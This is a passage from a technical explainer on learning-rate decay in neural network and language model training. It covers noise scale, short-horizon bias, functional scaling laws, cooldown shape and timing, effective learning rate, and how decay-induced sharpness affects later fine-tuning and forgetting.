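Without noise, η* has no general tendency to fall. If the gradient shrinks to a tenth of its size without changing direction, |g|² and gᵀHg both fall a hundredfold, and η* stays the same. Noise changes this because it usually doesn't shrink with the gradient. Suppose that early in training the noise term equals gᵀHg, so that η* is half its noise-free value. Once the gradient has shrunk to a tenth, the noise term is 100 times gᵀHg, and η* is only about 1% of its noise-free value. (The Resource model's best rate also falls during training, but there the reason is that fewer skills remain to be learned.)

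McCandlish and colleagues call the ratio tr(HΣ)/gᵀHg the noise scale. It is the batch size at which noise and overshooting raise the loss by the same amount. For an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a simplified version of this ratio ranged from 2,000 to 100,000 images during the main phase of training and reached hundreds of thousands or millions near the end.

Decay itself causes part of that growth, so that part is not a reason to decay the rate. The ImageNet run cut its learning rate three times, and each cut lets the weights settle closer to the minimum, where the gradient is smaller but the noise is not. For the single weight from the section on gradient noise, the noise variance at the floor is about 2/(ηλ) times the squared gradient, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature, so halving the learning rate doubles this ratio.

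The formula implies that if the loss stops falling while the learning rate is held constant, the terms that lower and raise the loss must cancel, so the learning rate is exactly 2η*. Halving it then gives the largest immediate drop in loss, however much the network still has to learn. Following the formula at every step would therefore prevent long plateaus.

### One weight

With a single weight, following the formula at every step is the best possible schedule. Let λ = σ = 1, and let m be the average squared distance from the minimum, as before. One step gives

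m′ = (1 − η)²m + η²

This is smallest at η* = m/(m + 1), where m′ also equals m/(m + 1). Taking reciprocals gives

1/m′ = 1/m + 1

So 1/m grows by 1 at each step. Starting from m = 1, the best rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, a 1/t schedule like the one Robbins and Monro studied in 1951. After 100 steps the loss is 0.005, compared with 0.009 for the earlier two-stage schedule of 20 steps at 0.1 and 80 at 0.01.

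*No More Pesky Learning Rates* (2012) proposed setting the rate automatically with a formula of this kind, since it lowers the rate without a preset schedule. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, proved that with one weight, no other schedule gives a lower loss, however many steps are taken. This is because a smaller error now can never lead to a larger one later, so minimizing the error at each step also minimizes the final error. With these rates, the final weight is a plain average of its starting value and all the noisy estimates of the minimum, so every batch counts equally.

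For a general curvature λ, 1/m grows by λ²/σ² per step, and the best learning rate approaches 1/(λt). If one direction has 100 times the curvature of another, its best rate is eventually 100 times lower, but SGD uses the same rate for both.

### Why the best next step can be a bad schedule

In a simple example, two weights, x and y, have a loss of ½x² + 0.005y². The curvature is 1 along x and 0.01 along y. Training starts at x = 1 and y = 10, so each weight initially contributes 0.5 to the loss. The gradient noise has σ = 1 along x, and there is none along y.

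Following the one-step formula cuts η to about 0.02 within 100 steps, because reducing the noise in x is the quickest way to lower the loss. After 20 steps, the loss is 0.50, compared with 0.58 for a run that holds η at 0.5. But at the low rate, y moves very slowly. After 1,000 steps, the loss is still 0.34, nearly all of it from y. If the rate instead stays at 0.5 for 900 steps and follows the formula only for the last 100, the loss ends at about 0.005.

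Wu and colleagues call this problem short-horizon bias. They demonstrated it by choosing the learning rate and momentum for 250 steps on a noisy quadratic loss with 1,000 directions of different curvature. The schedule that minimized the loss one step ahead ended at a loss of 63.86. The best constant settings reached 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the loss at the end of the run reached 4.25. This last schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, while the loss in the steepest directions hardly fell, and then lowered the rate. Without noise, the one-step schedule matched the optimized one, and both were nearly constant. On a quadratic loss, short-horizon bias requires both noise and unequal curvatures.

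They found the same bias in small neural networks. They searched for the best decay schedule for a network that recognizes handwritten digits, over horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. The schedule tuned for 100 steps lowered the learning rate far too quickly, and its training loss after 20,000 steps was over a thousand times that of the schedule tuned for the full length. In other experiments, they adjusted the rate during training by looking five steps ahead, and the rate soon fell so low that progress nearly stopped.

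Real networks can have this problem even without noise. *Stepping on the Edge* (2024) reports that with exact gradients, one-step rules worked well on linear models but did worse than a tuned constant rate on deep networks. A likely reason is that a low rate tends to increase a network's sharpness (the maximum curvature of its loss), which makes the one-step formula lower the rate further.

Short-horizon bias can also mislead people reading loss curves. The loss would drop sharply at the start of a cooldown begun at almost any point in training, so the drop is not evidence that the cooldown started at the right time.

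### A formula for the whole loss curve

Choosing a schedule for a whole run requires a formula that links the final loss to every learning rate used along the way. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* derives one for a model that learns by adjusting the weights of a fixed set of features. Up to constant factors, the loss above its lowest possible value is

S(t) + Σ K(t − t_j) η_j²

Here t is the intrinsic time so far, and t_j is the intrinsic time at step j. S(t), the part of the task the model has not yet learned, depends only on t, so a higher learning rate reduces it faster. The sum is the noise. Step j adds noise in proportion to η_j², and K gives the share that remains after further training.

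The paper calls K the "forgetting kernel". Forgetting here means that the effect of old noise fades, which is desirable. It is unrelated to the loss of skills described in the section on forgetting.

The functions S and K have simple forms if the curvature of the k-th direction is k^(−q), with q above 1, and if noise is proportional to curvature, as measurements on real networks suggest. In a single direction, old noise fades exponentially with intrinsic time. Adding up many directions, some of them very flat, gives a slower power law:

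S(t) ≈ t^(−s)

K(t) ≈ t^(−(2 − 1/q))

The number s measures how easy the task is. Ten times as much intrinsic time cuts the unlearned part tenfold if s = 1, but only halves it if s = 0.3. The number q measures how quickly curvature falls from one direction to the next. A small q means that many directions matter, so the model has more capacity but noise fades more slowly. With q = 2, about a thousandth of the noise from a given step remains after 100 units of intrinsic time.

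Language models don't satisfy these assumptions exactly, but the formula still fits their loss curves. The researchers trained models of 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each. They fitted the formula's constants to runs whose learning rate dropped by a factor of √10 after 80% of training and again after 90%. The formula then accurately predicted the loss curves of runs with cosine and WSD schedules.

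They also used a fitted formula to search for the best schedule for another model, with 1 billion parameters. Nothing in the search favored a particular shape, but it produced a schedule much like WSD, with a final rate far below a tenth of the peak. Training the model on this schedule gave a lower final loss than cosine, WSD or the stepped schedule.

### Early decay for easy tasks, late decay for hard ones

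*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) solves for the schedule that minimizes this formula after N steps without the rate ever exceeding a stability limit.

They first fixed the total intrinsic time, T. This fixes S(T), so the best schedule is the one that leaves the least noise. Suppose that r units of intrinsic time remain at some step. The best rate there turns out to be proportional to 1/√K(r), which is roughly r^(1 − 1/(2q)). The rate is therefore high early on, when there is plenty of time for noise to fade, and low near the end. The rate is also the speed at which r runs out, and solving for r gives a rate that falls as

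(1 − x)^(2q − 1)

where x is the fraction of training completed. The remaining noise is about T^(1/q)/N, so the loss is roughly

T^(−s) + T^(1/q)/N

A larger T means more learning but also more noise. The best T is proportional to N^(q/(1 + sq)), and the peak rate is proportional to T/N.

When q = 2, the rate falls as (1 − x)³, so it starts falling immediately and reaches an eighth of its peak halfway through the run. If the task is also easy, with s = 1, the best T grows as N^(2/3) and the best peak rate shrinks as N^(−1/3), so a run 1,000 times as long should have a tenth of the peak rate.

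For a hard task with s = 0.3, the best T would grow as N^1.25, so the peak rate would have to increase with N and would exceed the stability limit in long enough runs. The best allowed schedule is therefore WSD, which stays at the limit for most of the run and then follows the same cubic decay at the end. The boundary between easy and hard tasks is s = 1 − 1/q, which is 0.5 here.

| With q = 2 | Easy task, s = 1 | Hard task, s = 0.3 |
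|---|---|---|
| Best peak rate | shrinks as N^(−1/3) | the stability limit |
| Start of decay | immediately | late in the run |
| Share of the run spent decaying | all of it | shrinks as N^(−0.13) |
| Shape of decay | (1 − x)³ | (1 − x)³ |
| Excess loss with the best schedule | N^(−0.67) | N^(−0.30) |
| Excess loss with the best constant rate | N^(−0.50) | N^(−0.23) |

In the hard case, the best cooldown takes up a smaller fraction of a longer run, though it still contains more steps. If it took up the last 20% of a 10,000-step run, it would take up about 15% of a 100,000-step run and 11% of a million-step run.

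Intuitively, on a hard task the model has so much left to learn that increasing intrinsic time helps more than reducing noise until near the end of training. On an easy task, noise soon becomes the larger problem.

These results are for SGD. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, studied sign descent on a similar model with noiseless labels. At a constant learning rate η, sign descent has a noise term proportional to η² that doesn't shrink with more training. WSD decay made the loss fall faster with compute when curvature fell off quickly and much of the target lay in flat directions. The same bound holds for cosine and linear decay. Their bounds on the noise are not tight enough to show whether decay improves the scaling in other cases.

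### Tests on neural networks

Li and colleagues tested the prediction about timing by training networks on an easier and a harder version of the same task. They held the learning rate constant, then lowered it linearly over the last part of the run, and varied the length of that part.

In one test, small two-layer networks learned two functions on a circle, and decay worked best when it started later for the harder function, which had much more fine detail. With a peak learning rate of 0.1, the best decay covered the last 50% of training for the harder function and all of training for the easier one. With a peak of 0.05, it covered the last 40% and the last 90%, though decaying from the start was almost as good for the easier function.

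The other test used CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 categories. One network had to name the category, and the other only had to tell animals from everything else. After the warmup, the best decay covered 40% of the remaining steps for the 100-way task and all of them for the two-way task. Halving the peak rate didn't change either share. Raising the batch size from 20 to 50 reduced the best share for the 100-way task to 20%. This fits the theory, because larger batches mean less noise and fewer steps, and so less intrinsic time.

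These results agree with the predicted direction, but they are a limited test. The CIFAR-100 networks trained for only five passes through the data, with three runs per setting. The peak rate was also the same for every length of decay. Schaipp and colleagues had already found that a peak that is too low makes short cooldowns look better, so the harder tasks may have needed a higher peak. Every decay was linear, so the tests provide no evidence about the exponent 2q − 1.

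It is also unclear what makes a language-modelling run "hard" in this sense. The fitted schedule from *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* suggests that pretraining counts as hard. Yet *ScheduleFree+* found that linear decay beat WSD when both were tuned. This is consistent with the theory, because on hard tasks linear decay over the whole run gives the same power of N as the best schedule. The two can differ only by a constant factor, which the theory doesn't determine.

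### Which decay shape is best?

Published advice on the shape of decay conflicts. As Li and colleagues point out, Defazio's and Bergsma's groups recommend linear decay, while Alexander Hägele and colleagues reported in 2024 that 1 − √x works better. Kairong Luo and colleagues fitted a formula to the loss curves of language models in 2025, searched for the schedule that minimized it, and obtained WSD with a decay close to (1 − x)^1.5. (In these formulas, x is the fraction of the decay completed.)

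The theory resolves much of this conflict, because a schedule can achieve the best power of N without having exactly the best shape. If the rate falls in proportion to (1 − x)^a near the end of training and the peak rate is well tuned, any a above q − 1 achieves that power. Linear decay has a = 1, as does 1 − √x, which is nearly a straight line as it approaches zero. Cosine decay has a = 2.

If a is below q − 1, noise from the last steps becomes the bottleneck on easy tasks. Li and colleagues simulated a case with q = 5 and s = 0.8, and a decay with a = 4.2 reached the best scaling, in which the loss falls as N^(−0.8). With cosine decay, the loss fell only as about N^(−0.71).

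The best exponent is exactly 1.5 if 2q − 1 = 1.5, which means q = 1.25. If that value is right for language models, every shape in the table below achieves the best scaling, and they differ only in constant factors. The last column applies their formula to a long run that decays from start to finish, giving each shape the same total intrinsic time.

| Shape | Rate left halfway | Rate left at 90% | Noise above the minimum, if q = 1.25 |
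|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.10 | 7% |
| 1 − √x | 0.29 | 0.05 | 4% |
| Cosine to zero | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1% |
| (1 − x)^1.5 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0% |

These percentages apply only to the noise part of the excess loss, so the effect on the total loss would be smaller. An imperfectly tuned peak rate can easily outweigh differences of this size. Comparing shapes at the same peak rate is also misleading, because they accumulate different amounts of intrinsic time. A 1 − √x decay accumulates only two-thirds as much intrinsic time as a linear decay of the same length and peak.

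The convex bounds in the section on noise-free gradients favour linear decay because they cover the worst possible loss function. The functional scaling law assumes a particular pattern of curvatures, so its best schedule can have a different shape without contradicting those bounds.

According to the theory, the final weights can't achieve the best scaling if the schedule's shape is fixed in absolute steps, as with 1/√t, instead of stretching to fit the length of the run. This holds even if the starting rate is tuned for each length. With q = 2 and s = 1, such a schedule does no better than about N^(−0.5), the same power as a constant rate. Averaging the weights can make up for this, which may be why 1/√t schedules with averaging came close to cosine in *Anytime Pretraining*.

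### Why the nominal rate can mislead

All of these formulas use η, the learning rate that the developers set. But normalization layers make a language model's output depend little on the norm ‖W‖ of each weight matrix, so the effective learning rate, which is η/‖W‖ for Adam, may matter more than η. If η falls to half its peak while ‖W‖ grows by half, the effective rate falls to a third of its earlier value.

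*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* tests whether the effective rate alone determines the loss curve. The researchers trained one model on a WSD schedule, then three more with nominal rates that rose linearly, fell linearly or followed a sine wave. At every step, they rescaled the weights of those three models so that their effective rates matched the first model's. The weights of the model with the rising rate therefore had to grow quickly during the steps when the first model was in its cooldown.

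The four loss curves nearly coincided. For a Llama-style model with 124 million parameters, the other three runs differed from the first by an average of 0.0018 to 0.0026. For a 586-million-parameter model that uses only some of its weights for each token, they differed by 0.0030 to 0.0041. For comparison, repeating a run of the smaller model with different starting weights changed the loss by 0.011 on average, and repeating it with the data in a different order changed the loss by 0.016. Over 26 comparisons, with three optimizers, three datasets and models of up to 1 billion parameters, the median gap was 0.0025 and every gap was below 0.005.

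The drop in loss typical of a cooldown depends on the effective learning rate falling, so it can occur even while the learning rate itself rises, as long as the weights grow fast enough.

The match depends on the design of the network. The models normalized the queries and keys, two sets of vectors that attention layers compare with each other. Removing this normalization raised the average gap from 0.0023 to 0.0052. When the researchers also fixed the scaling factors that the other normalization layers usually learn, the gap rose to 0.018. This is surprising because fixing those factors makes the network's output depend even less on the length of its weights. If that reduced dependence fully explained the match, the match should have improved. Nobody has yet explained why it got worse.

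The match also weakens if the nominal rate and the weights change too quickly. The researchers made both oscillate together, which left the effective rate unchanged. The average gap rose from 0.0028 with two cycles per run to 0.0075 with 32. Most of the extra gap was a ripple in the loss at the same frequency, not a lasting difference.

Weight decay seems to affect the loss mainly by changing the effective rate. The researchers trained a model without weight decay but adjusted its nominal rate to match the effective rate of a model with weight decay. The two loss curves differed by 0.0048 on average. They got a similar result with Hyperball, which holds the length of each weight matrix fixed. After a brief initial difference, the loss with ordinary weight decay matched the loss with Hyperball to within 0.0012 on average.

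Controlling the size of the weights directly also gave a lower final loss than weight decay alone. The nominal learning rate schedule stayed the same, but the weights were allowed to grow faster late in training, which made the effective learning rate fall further.

The functional scaling law also works better with the effective rate. The researchers fitted it to four runs without Hyperball and used it to predict two runs with Hyperball. The typical error was 0.021 with the effective rate and 0.25 with the nominal rate.

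Two groups can use the same nominal learning rate decay with different amounts of weight decay and end up with different effective schedules, which may explain some of the conflicting advice about schedule shapes. A constant nominal rate also does not keep the effective rate constant if the weights are growing. The best schedules in the theory are probably better read as schedules for the effective rate, at least as far as the loss is concerned. The researchers caution that two runs with the same loss curve may still have different weights and perform differently on other tasks.

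## What does decay cost when training continues?

Developers usually keep training a model after pretraining, on newer text, a special subject or examples of the behaviour they want. This further training provides another test of why decay works. If decay only removed noise, a decayed model would keep all the progress made before decay began, with less noise in its weights. It should then be at least as good a starting point for more training as the checkpoint where its decay began.

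This seems to hold when the data stays the same. WSD-S, which continues from decayed models, usually did slightly better than ordinary WSD, which discards them. However, when researchers continued training a decayed model on its original data in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), the loss rose by up to 0.1 after they raised the rate to 3 × 10⁻⁴, and by up to 0.2 at 6 × 10⁻⁴. A rise like this is expected from the noise floor, although the models were slow to recover. Changing the data as well increased the peaks to 0.35 and 0.45.

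When the later training uses different data, several studies find that a decayed model is the worse starting point.

### Pretraining without decay

*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* compares learning rate schedules in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 350 and 500 billion tokens of educational web text. At each size, one model kept the peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ until the end. The others decayed to a tenth of the peak or to zero on a cosine, linear or WSD schedule, with WSD decaying over the last quarter of training.

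Every model then went through supervised fine-tuning on example instructions and responses. The researchers tried learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ and, for each model, kept the rate that gave the best score on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges the responses. The final score is the average of AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

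They repeated the experiment with mid-training, a stage before fine-tuning in which the model trains on higher-quality data, and with a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. The table compares the undecayed model with the best decayed model on each measure. They gave the models with mid-training seven tests instead of three.

| Model and training | Extra loss before fine-tuning | Lead after fine-tuning (points) |
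|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, 350 billion tokens | 0.071 | 0.3 |
| 8 billion, 500 billion tokens | 0.127 | 1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | 0.048 | 0.7 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | 0.062 | 0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | 0.102 | 1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | 0.055 | 1.4 |

In all six comparisons, the undecayed model had a higher loss but a better score after fine-tuning. Its leads were small, however, and each comparison used only one pretrained model per schedule. It also did not lead on every test. In the first two comparisons, a model decayed to zero on a WSD schedule had the best MMLU score after fine-tuning (36.7 against 35.9 for the undecayed model at 1 billion parameters, and 43.7 against 42.7 at 8 billion). Decay's benefit for general knowledge therefore seems to have survived fine-tuning.

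With mid-training, much of the lead of models trained without decay comes from GSM8K, a test of school maths. Two of the 8-billion-parameter models had the same pretraining without decay, but only one had its learning rate decayed during mid-training. Before fine-tuning, they scored about the same on GSM8K, at 53.9 with decay and 52.8 without. After fine-tuning, the decayed model scored 34.5 and the other 54.7. On the remaining six tests, the decayed model was slightly ahead on average. The prompts contained eight worked examples before fine-tuning and only one afterwards, so the drop in the decayed model's score may overstate how much maths skill it lost.

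Models whose learning rate had already decayed during pretraining started mid-training at a tenth of the peak rate, and the rate never went back up, so they probably learned less from the better data. At 8 billion parameters, they scored only 36 to 42 on GSM8K before fine-tuning. Afterwards they scored 37 to 47, better than the model whose rate decayed only during mid-training. Their low scores before fine-tuning result from decaying the rate too early and don't show that decay makes a model fragile.

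### How decay could make a model fragile

In the proposed mechanism, a lower learning rate first lets the weights settle in sharper regions, for the reasons given in the section on noise-free gradients. In the experiment without decay, the researchers measured sharpness by estimating the total curvature over all directions, not just the largest curvature. It rose steadily under cosine and linear schedules, and rose under WSD once decay began. The decayed models ended up two to three times as sharp as the undecayed one, on both pretraining and fine-tuning data.

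The next step is that fine-tuning damages a sharp model more. After long pretraining, the gradient on the old data is small, so if fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d, the loss on the old data rises by about

½κd²

where κ is the curvature in the direction of movement. This formula comes from *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*. With d = 0.5 and κ = 0.4, the damage is 0.05. If decay triples κ, the damage is 0.15, and keeping it at 0.05 would mean moving the weights only 0.29.

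In models of 60 million parameters, this prediction was usually higher than the actual damage. It was close at low fine-tuning learning rates and poor at high ones, where the weights move too far for a single curvature value to describe their path. Curvature therefore gives a rough upper limit on the damage.

A sharper model may also change more for the same amount of learning. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* examined single fine-tuning steps on a 1-billion-parameter model. As the researchers lengthened a step, the model's internal representations changed in proportion, but the fine-tuning loss fell by less and less. A simple version of this has a step of length a that lowers the fine-tuning loss by ga − ½ha², where g is the slope and h the curvature. The movement per unit of improvement is then

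1/(g − ½ha)

With g = 1, h = 1 and a = 0.5, this is 1.33, and tripling h raises it to 4. Since h and a appear only as a product, a sharper model behaves like one fine-tuned at a higher learning rate. The researchers saw the same equivalence when they fixed the fine-tuning rate and compared early checkpoints with later, sharper ones.

The simplest noise model can't produce this effect because its curvature λ is constant. Lowering the learning rate in this model changes where the weights sit in the valley but not how steep the valley is.

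### Sharpness and forgetting in SmolLM3

The same study looked for the mechanism in five public language models with checkpoints from throughout pretraining. Measuring sharpness directly would have taken too much compute, so the researchers estimated it by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the two models trained with WSD schedules, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, this estimate stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall.

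They then fine-tuned checkpoints for 500 steps on a dataset of helpful and harmless responses. For SmolLM3 at high fine-tuning learning rates, the drop in accuracy on general tasks was sharply larger for checkpoints saved after pretraining decay began. Fine-tuning changed the model's internal representations by a constant amount for checkpoints from before the decay, and by more for later ones.

The timing suggests that decay was the cause, but developers often change the data when decay starts, and the researchers don't claim to have proved it. They tried to test this by continuing SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 steps from a late checkpoint, once at a constant rate and once with a decay to zero over the last 1,000 steps. Sharpness was similar in both runs and, if anything, fell slightly. The researchers suspect that the experiment was too short or that switching to another dataset disturbed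 it.

This failure matters less than it might, because the experiment on pretraining without decay did compare schedules on the same data and found a clear difference in sharpness. Its evidence linking sharpness to fine-tuning results is weaker. Among the seven 1-billion-parameter models, sharper ones tended to score lower after fine-tuning (correlation −0.71), but with only seven models, a correlation at least that strong would appear by chance about 7% of the time if the two were unrelated.

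### How long should the cooldown be?

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* tests this more directly. It compares 60-million-parameter models trained on 192 billion tokens with WSD schedules that all ended at a tenth of the peak rate and differed only in the length of the cooldown. A cooldown covering 20% of training gave the lowest pretraining loss.

They then fine-tuned each model on computer code at many learning rates. For each run, they measured learning by the loss on code and forgetting by the loss on the original web text. Shorter cooldowns consistently gave a better trade-off between the two. The best cooldown was 5% of training, the shortest they tried, so the optimum could be shorter still. They saw similar trends with other fine-tuning datasets.

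Higher peak learning rates had a similar effect. The trade-off kept improving up to the highest peak tested, which was ten times the peak that gave the lowest pretraining loss.

*Forgetting in Language Models* varied the pretraining and fine-tuning learning rates separately in its experiment on English and Spanish, and higher pretraining rates reduced later forgetting. Every model began fine-tuning with the same English loss, so differences in starting loss don't explain the benefit. However, these runs stopped at a target loss instead of following a cosine decay, so they show how the size of the learning rate affects forgetting, not how lowering it during training does.

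### Other explanations

A decayed model might seem fragile only because its fine-tuning rate is too high. This objection applies fully to the SmolLM3 result, which used the same fine-tuning rates for every checkpoint. It applies less to the experiment on pretraining without decay, which used the best rate found for each model. That rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the undecayed 1-billion-parameter model and 10⁻⁴ for all the decayed ones, as expected if sharper models need lower rates. The undecayed model still performed better, though the search was coarse and may have missed the best rate for some models.

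The cooldown experiment covered more than 40 fine-tuning rates, so a poorly matched rate is unlikely to explain its result. The researchers also rounded the weights to 4 bits, a common way to make models cheaper to run. Rounding involves no learning rate, yet the model with a 10% cooldown had a lower loss afterwards than the one with a 20% cooldown, despite having a higher loss before.

Another possible explanation is that decayed models lose more accuracy because they start with more. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate brings back the noise that decay removed, which cancels an improvement that a plateau checkpoint never had. The drop in accuracy would then jump at the start of decay even if the fine-tuned model ended up no worse. This could account for part of SmolLM3's jump in forgetting, which was measured from each checkpoint's own starting score. It can't account for the result of the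 cooldown experiment, which compared the models' final losses.

The undecayed models may also have learned more. In the experiment on pretraining without decay, they accumulated 14% more intrinsic time than models on a WSD schedule that decayed to zero, and twice as much as those on cosine or linear schedules that decayed to zero. Fine-tuning ended with its own decay to zero, which could have removed much of the noise and revealed that progress. This could explain part of the undecayed models' lead even if the decayed models were not fragile.

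Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, developed a similar idea for models that continue pretraining on a new kind of text. They fitted loss curves with

loss = L₀ + A(S₁ + S₂)^(−α) − C₁R₁ − C₂R₂ + B[1 − (1 + ES₂)^(−β)]

S₁ and S₂ are the intrinsic times of the original and new stages, R₁ and R₂ measure how much the rate has fallen in each, and the last term is the effect of changing the data. The other letters are fitted constants. For the loss on the new text, C₂ is usually larger than C₁, so decay lowers that loss more if it happens while the model is training on the new text. If the rate has already decayed on the old text, less of that benefit is left to gain.

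In the experiments, models whose learning rate had decayed less before the switch reached a lower final loss on the new text, whether the new stage began at the old stage's final rate or first warmed up to a set rate. The warmup matters because, without it, the models with more decay would also have trained at a lower rate in the new stage. The formula has no term for sharpness, so it could explain how early decay raises the later loss even if it does the model no damage.

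Long pretraining can also make a model fragile regardless of the schedule. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) called this catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo, a 1-billion-parameter model, and one trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than one trained on 2.3 trillion. Those checkpoints came from a single run, so the later one also had a lower learning rate. To remove this difference, the researchers trained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and decayed the learning rate to zero for each one. The models trained on more tokens were still more easily damaged by fine-tuning and by random noise in the weights.

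Their theory shows how this can happen in a two-layer linear network with d inputs and outputs. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s². But if someone later adds noise of variance γ² to each weight, having learned that feature raises the loss by 2dγ²s. Learning it therefore makes the disturbed network worse if s is below 2dγ². Since these networks learn strong features first, long enough training reaches features below this threshold. The theory assumes infinitely small steps, so the learning rate plays no part in it.

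Limited capacity is a related cause of forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that small models trained on very large amounts of text could not learn Spanish without losing English. In models with spare capacity, text they had generated prevented forgetting about as well as the original data.

### Reducing sharpness without changing the schedule

One experiment isolates the effect of sharpness from most of these alternatives. The researchers who ran the cooldown experiment took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, already trained on 4 trillion tokens, and trained two copies on 50 billion more tokens each while the learning rate fell linearly. Both copies used the same schedule and data, but one used AdamW and the other used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM takes a short step uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights, which steers training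 away from places where the loss rises steeply nearby.

Before fine-tuning, the SAM copy scored slightly lower than the AdamW copy, averaging 42.9 on a set of benchmarks against 43.2. When both had reached the same fine-tuning loss, the SAM copy had forgotten 31% less than the AdamW copy after training on one set of maths problems, 22% less after training on another and 35% less after training on general instructions. After training on text about music, it had forgotten no less. Rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered the SAM copy's score to 40.6 and the AdamW copy's to 38.9.

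Intrinsic time and decay were the same for both copies, so neither can explain the difference. SAM may change more than sharpness, but in the 60-million-parameter models it did lower the curvature along the direction of fine-tuning. Much of the harm from decay therefore seems to come from where the weights settle, and developers can reduce it while still decaying the learning rate. SAM takes more computing time because it needs two gradients per step, but using it only during a cooldown that covers 10% of training adds about 10% to the total.

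A schedule tuned only for the lowest pretraining loss can produce a model that is harder to train later. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing an undecayed version for others to build on, as do the researchers who trained models without decay. With WSD, this requires no extra training, because the last checkpoint on the plateau is the undecayed version.
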